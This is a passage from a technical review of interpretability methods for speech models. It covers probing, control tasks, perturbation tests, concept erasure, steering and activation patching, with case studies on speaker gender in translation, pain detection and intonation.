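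The simplest remedy is to test the map with a different operation from the one used to make it, such as adding noise if the map was made by filling regions with average energy. Another is an insertion test, which starts from a degraded input and restores the highest-scoring regions first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the standard versions for images, where insertion starts from a blurred picture and deletion sets pixels to zero. A map that does well on both tests is less likely to depend on one fill. *Listening with Attention* (2026) uses both tests for speech recognition but treats the results only as indirect evidence of faithfulness.

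Comparing maps from different attribution methods is less helpful. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and methods that share a bias could agree even when they are wrong.

Checking attributions against word timings or marked phonemes avoids the circularity, but no one can mark the correct region for gender in an ordinary recording. Researchers could create recordings with a known answer by splicing one word spoken by a woman into a man's sentence. If the translation changes from masculine to feminine, a valid attribution map should highlight that word. Splicing in the same word from another recording of the man would show whether the edit itself produces high scores.

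## What probing shows and what it leaves open

When a change to a recording has no effect on a model's output, the model may lack the altered information or may encode it without using it. The experiment by Choi and colleagues with male and female voices did not determine which was the case. Probing can help determine this because it examines the model's internal states directly.

### Training a probe

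To train a gender probe, a researcher runs recordings through a model and saves the internal vectors from one layer. The model itself stays unchanged. The probe learns to predict the speaker's gender from the saved vectors, and the researcher then tests it on other recordings. A simple probe averages a recording's vectors over time into one vector h and computes

p(gender | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training sets the weights W and b, and softmax turns the probe's outputs into probabilities. If the probe predicts gender much better than chance, the layer seems to contain information about gender.

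However, a powerful probe can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, a text model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so a probe had to memorize them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

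| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real labels but 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer made the probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0).

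Control tasks have their own weakness, because they assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding conflicting results. The probing method under test reached 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If a model's vectors clearly identify each word, for instance, any word-by-word labelling becomes easier to memorize. Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that a probe may have exploited spurious features.

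### Why the test needs new speakers

The speaker is often the easiest thing to memorize in speech data. A probe, like the gender classifiers of Shen and colleagues, could learn to recognize individual voices if the same people appear in the training and test recordings.

A control task for this shortcut would give each speaker a random label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for text models. Its probes could exploit a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so the control assigns a random label to each position. Speech research has a simpler remedy, which is to test the probe only on speakers who were not in the training set.

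*Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) found that the accuracy of speech-based depression detectors fell substantially on new speakers, regardless of architecture. Keeping all segments of a recording in the same split did not prevent the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of emotion recognizers, calls this drop the speaker-memorization gap. Both papers studied complete classifiers, but a probe can also rely on memorized speakers. The gender probe of Züfle and colleagues may have done so, since they split the MuST-SHE recordings in half and did not report keeping speakers apart.

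Testing a probe on new speakers does not rule out every shortcut. If people with low voices tend to report more pain, a pain probe could beat chance on new speakers by detecting low voices. To check this, a researcher could shuffle the pain labels among each speaker's own recordings and train a second probe. If the second probe did as well as the first, neither would be detecting changes in pain within a speaker. This check is impossible for gender, because all of a speaker's recordings have the same label.

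### Reading speaker gender from three translation models

Fucci and colleagues probed the multilingual Transformer for which Conti and colleagues later made contrastive maps, along with SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. Earlier studies had usually averaged the vectors over time or taken the maximum of each component. Fucci and colleagues suspected that this hid information present only at some positions, so they built a probe with attention:

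K = XW_K, V = XW_V

a = softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

o = aV

X contains the recording's vectors, each with d numbers. The query q is a single learned vector, the same for every recording. Comparing q with each row of K gives the attention weights a, which add up to 1. The output o is the average of the rows of V, weighted by a. A linear layer then classifies o as "She" or "He". The decoder of a translation model accesses the encoder's output through a similar mechanism, so the probe roughly imitates that access.

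The probes' training set had 5,061 recordings of 1,417 people, none of whom appeared in the test sets. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each gender, then averages the two genders' scores. Random guessing gives about 50 on a balanced test.

The results depended heavily on the probe's design. On general test recordings, the score for ZeroSwot's speech encoder was 54 with the maximum, 76 with the average and 90 with attention. A researcher who used only the maximum would have concluded that this encoder captures little about gender. Calling information unreadable therefore means only that a particular probe could not read it.

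The attention probe is also much larger than a linear one. If d is 1,000, W_K and W_V contain two million weights, and Fucci and colleagues do not report a control task. Two facts make memorization an unlikely explanation for the high scores. The test speakers were new, and the same design scored close to chance on some of the internal states. The table shows the averages for the MuST-SHE recordings, with the share of words referring to the speaker that each model made feminine:

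| Model | Probe F1 before the adapter | Probe F1 at the end | Feminine forms, women speaking | Feminine forms, men speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | no adapter | 94.6 | 78.5% | 7.8% |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7% | 25.1% |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3% | 9.8% |

Much of the information about gender that probes can detect disappears in the adapters that connect the speech encoders to the text translation models. Züfle and colleagues found a similar pattern when they probed systems that rate translations. They could easily recover speaker gender from versions that used Whisper, but barely from versions that used SONAR, an encoder trained to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors. They suggest that aligning speech with the meaning of text suppresses features of the voice.

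The attention weights also indicate where the probe found the information. Fucci and colleagues stretched or compressed each recording's weights to 100 positions and averaged them. For the Transformer and both speech encoders, the weights peaked early and then declined. Among linear probes at five separate positions, the one at the first position scored best each time. An encoder vector near the start can draw on the whole recording, so these results do not show that the models determine gender from the first sounds. They also do not show that the decoder uses the same positions.

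### How much the correlation can show

Fucci and colleagues report a very close relationship between the probe's F1 and gender accuracy in the translations. Their R² of 0.99 would mean that a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in accuracy. Recalculating R² from the published scores gives about 0.98, which is still very high.

The figure is based on nine points, from three models with three target languages each. The points form three tight clusters, one per model. Each model has only one probe, and its scores differ slightly between languages because the test recordings differ.

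The relationship disappears within the clusters. For SeamlessM4T, F1 rises from 51.7 on the Spanish test set to 55.6 on the Italian, while accuracy falls from 53.6% to 53.2%. The Transformer has its highest accuracy where its F1 is lowest. F1 and accuracy rise together only for ZeroSwot. The comparison is therefore effectively between three models, and two random rankings of three models agree one time in six.

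The models also differ in ways other than how well they encode gender. The Transformer learned translation from recorded talks, whereas the other two build on a text translation model. Text contains no voice to learn from, and training on it may strengthen the masculine default. Fitting speech to such a model could also remove information about the voice. Readability and accuracy would then be low in the same models even if neither affected the other. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation, but they take the result as support for the view that the models use acoustic information.

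The Transformer sometimes used the wrong gender in its translation even when the probe had identified the speaker's gender correctly. It used masculine forms for women in 33 such cases in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian, and feminine forms for men in two to four cases per language. Stereotypes explain only some of these errors. For example, the model wrote "un femminista" for a woman who called herself a feminist, and the feminine "adulta" for a man whose sentence also mentioned a woman.

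In other cases the probe was wrong and the translation was right. Most often, the probe labelled a man "She" while the translation was masculine, which happened 23 times for Spanish, 22 for French and 8 for Italian. These cases do not show that the decoder had better information than the probe, because defaulting to the masculine would also give the correct translation for men.

### Pain in the voice

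Li and colleagues' recordings allow a closer look at pain, because it varies within each speaker while the sentences stay neutral. The data set has 4,658 recordings from 51 people, including some in which the speakers say their pain rating aloud. Ratings of 4 or more out of 10 counted as pain.

Li and colleagues tested seven audio language models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-realtime. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for pain and no pain, so that guessing gives 50%. The models scored 48.1–50.2% from the audio of neutral sentences and 89.1–99.7% when the speakers stated their rating.

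Most of the models answered "no pain" to almost every neutral sentence, while gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the recordings without pain. Twenty labelled examples from the same speaker did not help. With them, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered "pain" 66% of the time, up from under 1%, but the increase was the same for recordings with and without pain.

The researchers then trained probes on Qwen2.5-Omni, using 41 speakers for training and 10 for testing. A probe with convolutional and recurrent layers achieved the best result, 74.1%, on the first block of the audio encoder. A linear probe on the same block reached 68.8%.

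These scores show that cues to pain enter the model, but they are weak evidence that the model has learned to represent pain. The first block's output is only one step from the spectrogram, so a powerful probe there is almost a separate pain detector trained on the audio. An ordinary classifier trained on 88 acoustic measurements, adjusted for each speaker, reached 65.7%. It did slightly better than the best probe at separating mild, moderate and severe pain (47.1% compared with 45.0%).

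The change in accuracy with depth is more informative about the model. For neutral sentences, the probe's accuracy peaked in the first encoder blocks and declined steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. For spoken ratings, it rose to almost 100% within the encoder and stayed there. A linear probe on Kimi-Audio showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that training for transcription and content causes models to lose acoustic detail as they gain information about the words.

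Some acoustic detail lasts to the final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, where a regression could still recover average pitch with an R² of about 0.5. To test whether the model could use this information, the researchers lowered and raised the pitch of each recording by 8 semitones and asked which version was higher. Qwen2.5-Omni was right 60% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, though it may have had trouble comparing two recordings rather than hearing pitch. Human listeners and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, although Gemini still could not detect pain.

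Li and colleagues wrote eight acoustic measurements into the prompt, each with its value and an explanation. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two recordings by the same speaker expressed pain, adding the measurements raised its accuracy from 49.5% to 81.7%. It reached 89.4% with the measurements and no audio. Qwen2.5-Omni reached 64.9% with the measurements alone.

Gemini could evidently reason about these cues in written form, but the gain was limited to comparisons. With a single recording, the four models tested stayed at chance, probably because a raw pitch or loudness value means little without the speaker's usual value. The prompt also told the models which properties to consider. Testing a prompt that names the same properties without their values would show how much of the gain came from that hint.

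### Perturbing the recordings that a probe reads

A probe's accuracy does not reveal which cues it relies on, but perturbation can. Li and colleagues altered one property of each test recording in both directions and measured the change in the probe's pain score:

effect = (y₊ − y₋) / (s₊ − s₋)

Here y₊ and y₋ are the pain scores after raising and lowering the property, and s₊ and s₋ are the changes in the property that the software actually achieved. Both are in standard deviations. A positive effect means raising the property makes the probe more likely to predict pain.

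| Property raised | Effect | 95% interval | Predictions changed by raising / lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency energy | 0.62 | 0.59 to 0.66 | 22% / 18% |
| Length of pauses | −0.68 | −1.44 to −0.11 | 31% / 24% |
| Average pitch | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.34 | 11% / 18% |
| Loudness | 0.13 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 3% / 4% |
| Speaking rate | −0.14 | −1.03 to 0.23 | 22% / 26% |

Changing the speaking rate altered about as many predictions as changing the high-frequency energy. But speeding the recordings up and slowing them down both moved the score towards pain, by 0.57 standard deviations on average, so the last column alone is not enough to conclude that the probe relies on rate.

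Null resynthesis showed that the probe was responding to traces of the stretching. The effect of rate was −1.84 when compared with a version that the software had "stretched" by a factor of 1, but only 0.06 when compared with a version that it had stretched and then restored to its original length. Of these two versions, only the second contains the traces.

The effect of pauses is less certain than that of high-frequency energy, because its interval is wide and the researchers could not calculate the comparisons with null versions. Loudness hardly affected the probe, which is surprising because it had one of the strongest correlations with pain in the training data. The analysis used only the probe's predictions, so it does not explain how Qwen2.5-Omni itself answers.

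### Combining probes with perturbations

A probe and a perturbation experiment on the same property can give four combinations of results:

| | Output changes with the property | Output does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe can read the property** | The model probably uses it. Example: speaker gender in the Transformer | The information is available but unused in this task. Example: speaking style in Qwen2-Audio |
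| **Probe cannot read the property** | The information is somewhere else, or in a form the probe misses. Example: object counts in a vision model | The model has probably lost it. Example: speaker gender in SeamlessM4T |

The Transformer belongs in the top left because its probe scored about 95 and its translations often changed gender in the deletion test. Even here, the probe and the decoder could depend on different cues. For example, the probe might detect gender from pitch while the decoder uses formants. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found this kind of mismatch in a text model, where removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the output much more often than removing features that only the probe relied on.

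*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of information that a probe can read but the model does not use. The study used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing, and tested each probe on a speaker absent from its training data. Probes identified the style with 78–80% accuracy throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, where chance is 14.3%. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right only 19.7% of the time overall and 1.2% of the time for whispers.

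Qwen2.5-Omni has a nearly identical encoder. Its style information became less readable with depth, falling from 81% to 74%, but it answered correctly 53.7% of the time, and 93.9% of the time for whispers. The other model's style information was more readable, yet that model used it less, which is the reverse of the trend across the three translation models. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to generate speech, though the two models also differ in the components after the encoder.

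Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's is not entirely fair, because the probe was trained on the seven labels, while the researchers had to match the model's free descriptions to them by keyword. Comparing how much each model's answers vary avoids this problem. Qwen2-Audio described the tone the same way for all seven versions of 31% of the sentences, compared with 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni.

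A model may not use one property of the voice, or it may not use the recording at all. Züfle and colleagues tested whether translation-rating systems used the audio by giving them the wrong recordings. For a system built on Whisper's encoder, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.18 to 0.15, so the system had made little use of the audio. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04, so that model did use the recording. But its ratings did not reflect the speaker's gender, even though a probe could read gender from its internal states. A model can also use information in one task but not in another, as Qwen2.5-Omni's answers about tone and pain suggest.

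A probe can miss information that affects a model's output if the model spreads that information over many vectors. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the vectors for individual objects, yet replacing those vectors changed the model's answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to read from the same positions, but replacing the vectors there had no effect.

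After ZeroSwot's adapter, information about the speaker's gender is weak but readable, and the translations reflect about as much of it as the probe can find. The probe scored only 61, yet the model wrote feminine forms about twice as often for women as for men. The low score is partly due to a skew towards "She". The probe identified 86–90% of the women but only 38–40% of the men, for a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Treating the gender of each translated word as a guess about the speaker also gives 63%. Some of the difference between women and men may come from what they talk about.

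Chroma, another model that Koduru and colleagues examined, is a better candidate for holding information in a form that probes miss. The readability of style fell from 85% in its audio encoder to 57% at the start of a later component, then recovered to 80% within that component. A larger probe did no better at the low point. Unless the information arrived by another route, it must have been present at the low point in a form that neither probe could read.

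When a probe finds nothing and perturbation does not change the output, the simplest explanation is that the model has lost the information, but a weak probe and a weak perturbation would give the same result. The evidence that SeamlessM4T loses gender information is stronger because the same probe design recovered more of it before the adapter than after.

Perturbing the input cannot distinguish a model that ignores information from one that has lost it, because the output stays the same in both cases. It also does not show which layer holds the information. Probing can locate information but cannot show whether the model uses it, because a probe can read a property either way. Using both methods narrows the possibilities to a single case, but it does not establish that the output depends on the particular information that the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the internal state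 itself, for example by patching or erasure.

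## Intervening on the model's internal states

To find out which internal information a model's output depends on, researchers change the model's vectors while it runs and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

They mainly use erasure, direction injection and activation patching. A small invented example shows how these differ. Suppose an internal state consists of two numbers. The first averages 3 for women and 1 for men, and the second is unrelated to gender. A researcher edits the state (1.5, 4), which comes from a recording of a man:

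| Method | What the researcher does | Edited state |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Sets the first number to the overall average, 2, in every recording | (2, 4) |
| Direction injection | Adds the women's average minus the men's, (2, 0) | (3.5, 4) |
| Activation patching | Inserts the state from a recording of a woman | (3.2, 0.5) |

Erasure tests whether the model needs the property, while direction injection and patching test whether changing the state can change the output. Patching also replaces the second number, so its effect could come from something other than gender.

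### Erasing gender from speech recognizers

Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, erased gender from two speech recognizers, based on wav2vec2 and HuBERT, and measured the effect on their transcripts. They used LEACE (Least Squares Concept Erasure), which relies on a mathematical fact. If women and men have the same average vector, no linear probe can use the vectors to predict gender better than chance. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

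f(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the average of all the vectors. W rescales them so that they vary equally and independently in every direction, P picks out the part associated with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Later layers could rebuild what an earlier edit removed, so the researchers erased gender after every layer in turn. The table shows the word error rates:

| Test recordings | wav2vec2 before | wav2vec2 after | HuBERT before | HuBERT after |
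|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 19.23% | 21.57% |
| LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 2.07% | 2.90% |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect of erasing gender directions as slight in most cases. It was slight for wav2vec2, but HuBERT's errors rose by 12% on TIMIT and by 40% on LibriSpeech. This rise does not prove that HuBERT uses gender, because the erased directions may also help distinguish speech sounds, or the repeated edits may have produced vectors unlike any that arose in training. Erasing random directions in the same way would show how much damage the editing does by itself.

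The wav2vec2 experiment also shows only that the recognizer's last step does not need gender information, not that the whole recognizer works without it. After the erasure, a simple non-linear probe could still read gender, especially in the early layers, and those layers made it almost fully readable to linear probes again. Only the last two layers did not recover it, and they are followed by just one linear step, which turns each vector into a speech symbol.

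Krishnan and colleagues also probed ten evenly spaced positions in each recording. In the last four layers, they could detect the speaker's gender only at the first and last positions, which often contain silence. In translation models, Fucci and colleagues' probes detected gender best near the start of the encoder output. Both results suggest that an encoder can store information about the voice far from the sounds that conveyed it.

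Accent is harder to separate from the words, because people with different accents pronounce the same sounds differently. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) found eight directions that distinguished seven English accents in an early layer of wav2vec2, and halved the layer's activations along them. The average word error rate rose from 32.7% to 33.0%, and the gap between the best and worst accents widened from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Parekh concludes that the model's accent features are deeply entangled with the ones it needs for recognition. The evidence for this is weak, because the changes are small, the test used 700 recordings, and there was no comparison with halving random directions. Halving also leaves the accent information in place, since a new linear probe could recover it by doubling its weights along those directions.

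### Steering towards another group of speakers

Direction injection, also called steering, replaces a state h with

h + αd, where d = μ₊ − μ₋

The direction d is the difference between the average states of two classes, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, used this method to improve recognition of accented speech. They calculated d from pairs of recordings of the same text, one in accented and one in standard English, and added it to one layer of Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Word error rates fell for all eight accents, for example from 37.3% to 3.5% for Canadian speakers and from 14.3% to 10.2% for Hindi speakers. Layers 15 to 19 of the encoder's 32 worked best, while edits near the end often made recognition much worse.

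These figures may overstate the benefit. Sun and colleagues chose half of the test recordings from those the model had transcribed perfectly and half from those with errors. If the two halves contained similar numbers of words, the Canadian recordings with errors must have had an error rate of about 75%. At that rate, the model may often have failed to transcribe the speech at all, and many kinds of edit might have helped. The researchers also do not describe a separate set of recordings for choosing the best layer and strength.

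Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found much smaller effects in Whisper, HuBERT and wav2vec2. After an exploratory search, they selected 22 settings and ran them again. The number of errors clearly fell in nine, but never by as much as 0.7 percentage points. Moving the internal states further did not reliably improve the transcripts:

| Recognizer and direction | Recordings that a probe assigned to the target group | Word error rate |
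|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2, male to female | 8.1% → 99.9% | 36.76% → 36.88% |
| HuBERT, teens to forties | 17.9% → 98.5% | 27.62% → 27.18% |
| HuBERT, Spanish to English | 2.8% → 47.2% | 11.96% → 11.27% |

In the wav2vec2 example, later layers undid almost all of the change. By the end of the encoder, the probe assigned about 40% of the recordings to the female group with or without the edit. Even where errors fell, they may not have fallen because of the direction's connection with age or accent. Bourrel and colleagues recommend placebo tests with random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and the opposite direction.

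### Patching a state from another recording

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds from spectrograms. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced one component's output with the same component's output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. This worked for the corresponding component in any of the first three blocks.

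Rain and a vacuum cleaner differ in many ways, so the patch shows where information about the sound passes through the network but not which property of the sound matters. To narrow this down, the donor and recipient recordings can have the same words and differ only in voice or intonation, so that the patch transfers mainly that difference. Such pairs can be made by altering a recording in a controlled way or by recording one person saying a sentence in two ways.

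For example, a researcher could run a translation model on a recording of a man saying "I have become a student" and insert the encoder vectors from a copy with raised formants. If "diventato" changed to "diventata", the inserted vectors would carry the information that changed the gender. The copy has the same timing, so each vector has an exact counterpart, and the researcher could patch only the vectors for "I". This would test whether the decoder takes information about the voice from that position, but it would not show which sounds supplied that information. Vectors from a null resynthesis would serve as a control.

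A donor can also disrupt a model instead of supplying an alternative. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, generated 700 sentences in which the spoken word was less plausible than one that sounds similar, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio did so in 251. The researchers then patched components with their activations for white noise:

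ã = (1 − α)a + αa_noise

With α = 1, the noise activation completely replaces the original one, a. Patching often restored the spoken word:

| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caused by context | 153 | 251 |
| Restored by any patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Restored by patching the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Restored by patching the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

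White noise contains no words, so the information that identified the spoken word must have come from the original recording. In these cases, the models had the acoustic evidence, but context outweighed it.

Glazer and colleagues also infer that expectations from context arise partly in the encoder, which many researchers assume handles only sound. This inference is less certain, because they seem to count an error as restored if any one of many patches worked, and a disturbance could sometimes switch the answer between two similar words by chance. Applying the same patches to sentences that the models had transcribed correctly would show how often this happens.

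Patching gave a more localized result for repetition loops, in which Whisper writes the same text over and over. The researchers patched the decoder's cross-attention, which reads the encoder's vectors, with activations from a clean recording. Doing this in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Intervening on just one of the decoder's 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, stopped it in 78.1%. Interventions on self-attention and feed-forward layers had no measurable effect.

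Comparing patches at different depths requires care. *Why Can't They Remember?* (2026), a study of how audio language models remember sounds over several conversation turns, takes a donor state from the layer where a probe works best and inserts it into a failed run. Inserting the state far below that layer improved results by at most 7 percentage points, which the paper takes as evidence that the information is concentrated in the middle and upper layers. But lower layers don't normally receive states from so far above, and this mismatch could also explain the weak effect.

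### Intonation and emotion in four audio language models

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) combined probes with internal edits to find out why audio language models misjudge intonation and emotion. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on recordings of the same words spoken in different ways. In the IViE recordings, 72 people read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as both a statement and a question, though one of the three sentence pairs also differs in a pronoun. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. DeSTA2.5-Audio was not tested on CREMA-D, which was part of its training data, so there are eleven combinations of model and data set.

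For each combination, Peng and Nuchged asked whether the model perceived the difference, interpreted it correctly and used it in its answer. To test perception, they trained linear probes on the audio encoder and on its output to the language model. They tested the probes on new speakers and compared them with probes on a randomly initialized encoder.

To test interpretation, they applied the language model's output layer to an intermediate state, a method called the "logit lens". This gives early scores for answers such as "question" and "statement". They summarized these scores by AUC, the chance that a random question scores higher for "question" than a random statement does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

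To test use, they measured recall, which is the share of questions that the model identified, or the average across the four emotions. They compared the result for audio with two text conditions. One gave the model only the transcript, and the other added a written cue such as "(asking a question)". The share of the possible improvement that audio provided is

recovery = (audio − text only) / (text with cue − text only)

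If recall is 10% from the transcript, 90% with the cue and 38% from audio, recovery is 35%. Peng and Nuchged diagnosed underuse when the AUC was at least 0.75 but recall from audio was clearly below the reference with the cue. This was the case in seven of the eleven combinations:

| Model | Intonation (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underuse | 48%, underuse | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
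| Phi-4-multimodal | 31%, underuse | 23%, poorly perceived | 16%, poorly perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underuse | 92%, close to the reference | 43%, underuse |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underuse | excluded | 59%, underuse |

DeSTA2.5-Audio is the clearest case. It answered "statement" for every IViE recording, although its internal states separated questions from statements perfectly.

The evidence is weaker for the other three models on intonation. A linear probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of information about the answer from their states, out of a possible 1 bit. For Audio Flamingo 3, the confidence interval included zero. These models may have answered poorly because the internal signal was weak rather than because they failed to use it. The reference is also hard to match because the written cue practically gives the model the answer.

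### What steering shows about underuse

Peng and Nuchged then edited the state at the position where the model gives its answer, in the layer with the highest AUC. They split emotion into happy against sad and angry against neutral, which gave eighteen combinations. For each one, they measured how the log-odds of the answer changed with α. Positive log-odds mean that the model assigns a higher probability to "question", "happy" or "angry" than to the alternative.

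All eighteen slopes were positive, from 0.29 to 3.20 per unit of α, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Recall for the positive class reached 100% in fifteen combinations. The table shows some examples:

| Model and positive class | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry (CREMA-D) | 37% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, question (IViE) | 35% | 69% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
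| Phi-4-multimodal, angry (VESUS) | 12% | 13% | 16% | 27% | 65% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, question (IViE) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

High recall after steering does not mean that the model has become better at telling the classes apart. The researchers add the same vector to every recording, so a strong enough edit can push both classes towards one answer. Suppose an edit changes the log-odds of "question" by the same amount in four invented recordings:

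| Recording | Unedited | Moderate edit (+3.5) | Strong edit (+10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | −1 | 2.5 | 9 |
| Question B | −3 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Statement A | −4 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Statement B | −8 | −4.5 | 2 |

The unedited model classifies everything as a statement, even though both questions score higher than both statements. The moderate edit corrects this bias. The strong edit makes the model classify everything as a question, yet recall for questions is 100% with both edits.

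Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that strong steering also pushed some recordings from the other class over the boundary, but their tables give recall only for the positive class. Reporting accuracy for both classes at each value of α would show whether some moderate setting improves the answers overall. The experiment shows that editing the state can change the output, but not how much the unedited model relies on that state.

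Patching in states from real recordings supports the same conclusion. Peng and Nuchged inserted the state from a recording with the same words but the opposite class. All 36 average shifts were in the expected direction. Patching the first layer had almost no effect, which is consistent with little information from the audio having reached the answer position by then.

They also patched every position in the chosen layer, and some of the resulting shifts were in the wrong direction. They see this as further evidence that the answer position is what matters. But later layers work only from these states, so replacing all of them should reproduce the donor's answer. A more likely explanation is that the two recordings differed in length and their positions did not line up.

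In the intonation results for DeSTA2.5-Audio, patching in a question moved the log-odds by 7.15, while steering moved them by only 0.29 per unit of α. The two edits should be similar at α = 1, because the average difference between the donor and recipient states is roughly d. Peng and Nuchged say the steering slope was too small to overcome the model's preference for "statement", but this does not explain why patching had so much more effect.

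### Recovery through a few sparse features

Peng and Nuchged trained sparse autoencoders to find out whether a small part of the state was enough to change the answer. These networks rewrite a state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs turned each state of 3,072 to 4,096 numbers into 24,576 to 32,768 features, with 64 active.

They used gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the answer and kept the smallest set that accounted for 95% of the total. The sets contained between 33 and 102 features. Shifting only these features towards their average values for the positive class raised recall to 99% or 100% in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was Phi-4-multimodal on angry voices in VESUS, where recall rose from 9% to 78%.

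Some of the most influential features for emotion correlated with vocal energy, as strongly as 0.73 in Qwen2.5-Omni. The intonation features correlated with F0 slope at only about 0.3, so they may respond to something more complex than a rise in pitch. Like ordinary steering, the sparse edits can raise recall for one class without improving the model's ability to tell the classes apart.

Removing information is a better test of what the unedited model relies on. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) identified neurons associated with particular emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly made the models worse at recognising that emotion, while amplifying them biased the answers towards it. Similarly, erasing Peng and Nuchged's direction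 d and checking whether the answers got worse would show how much the models depend on it.

### How internal edits compare with changing the audio

| | Changing the audio | Changing internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's answers, or its probabilities for finer scores | The model's weights and the ability to edit a run |
| What the method can locate | Times, frequencies or properties of the voice | Layers, positions, components or directions |
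| Risk of unnatural states | The audio may be unlike real speech | The vectors may be unlike any the model produces |
| What a changed output shows | The model responds to the altered audio | The edited state can affect the output |

Researchers can study a closed model such as Gemini only by changing its input. With an open model they can also change its internal states, but testing every component takes many runs. Cirillo and colleagues describe a faster approximation, attribution patching, which multiplies the difference between the donor and original activations by the gradient of the output. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, but it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in activations.

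Unnatural states inside a model are harder to detect than unnatural recordings. A researcher can listen to an altered recording or run it through another recognizer, but vectors have no equally simple check. The size of the edit relative to the state gives some indication. In the Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal combinations that Peng and Nuchged measured, an edit with α = 1 was 8% to 19% as long as the state. At α = 8, the largest of these edits would be about one and a half times as long as the state. Patching uses vectors that the model produced, but inserts them into a different run.

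Internal edits alone also do not identify the acoustic cue. The direction from statements to questions reflects every consistent difference between the two sets of recordings, including pitch, duration and loudness. Calculating d from pairs of recordings that differ only in F0 would narrow it to the effects of pitch. A researcher could then erase that direction and raise the F0 of new recordings. If raising F0 no longer changed the model's answers, this would be evidence that pitch affects them through that direction, provided that erasing a random direction did not have the same effect.
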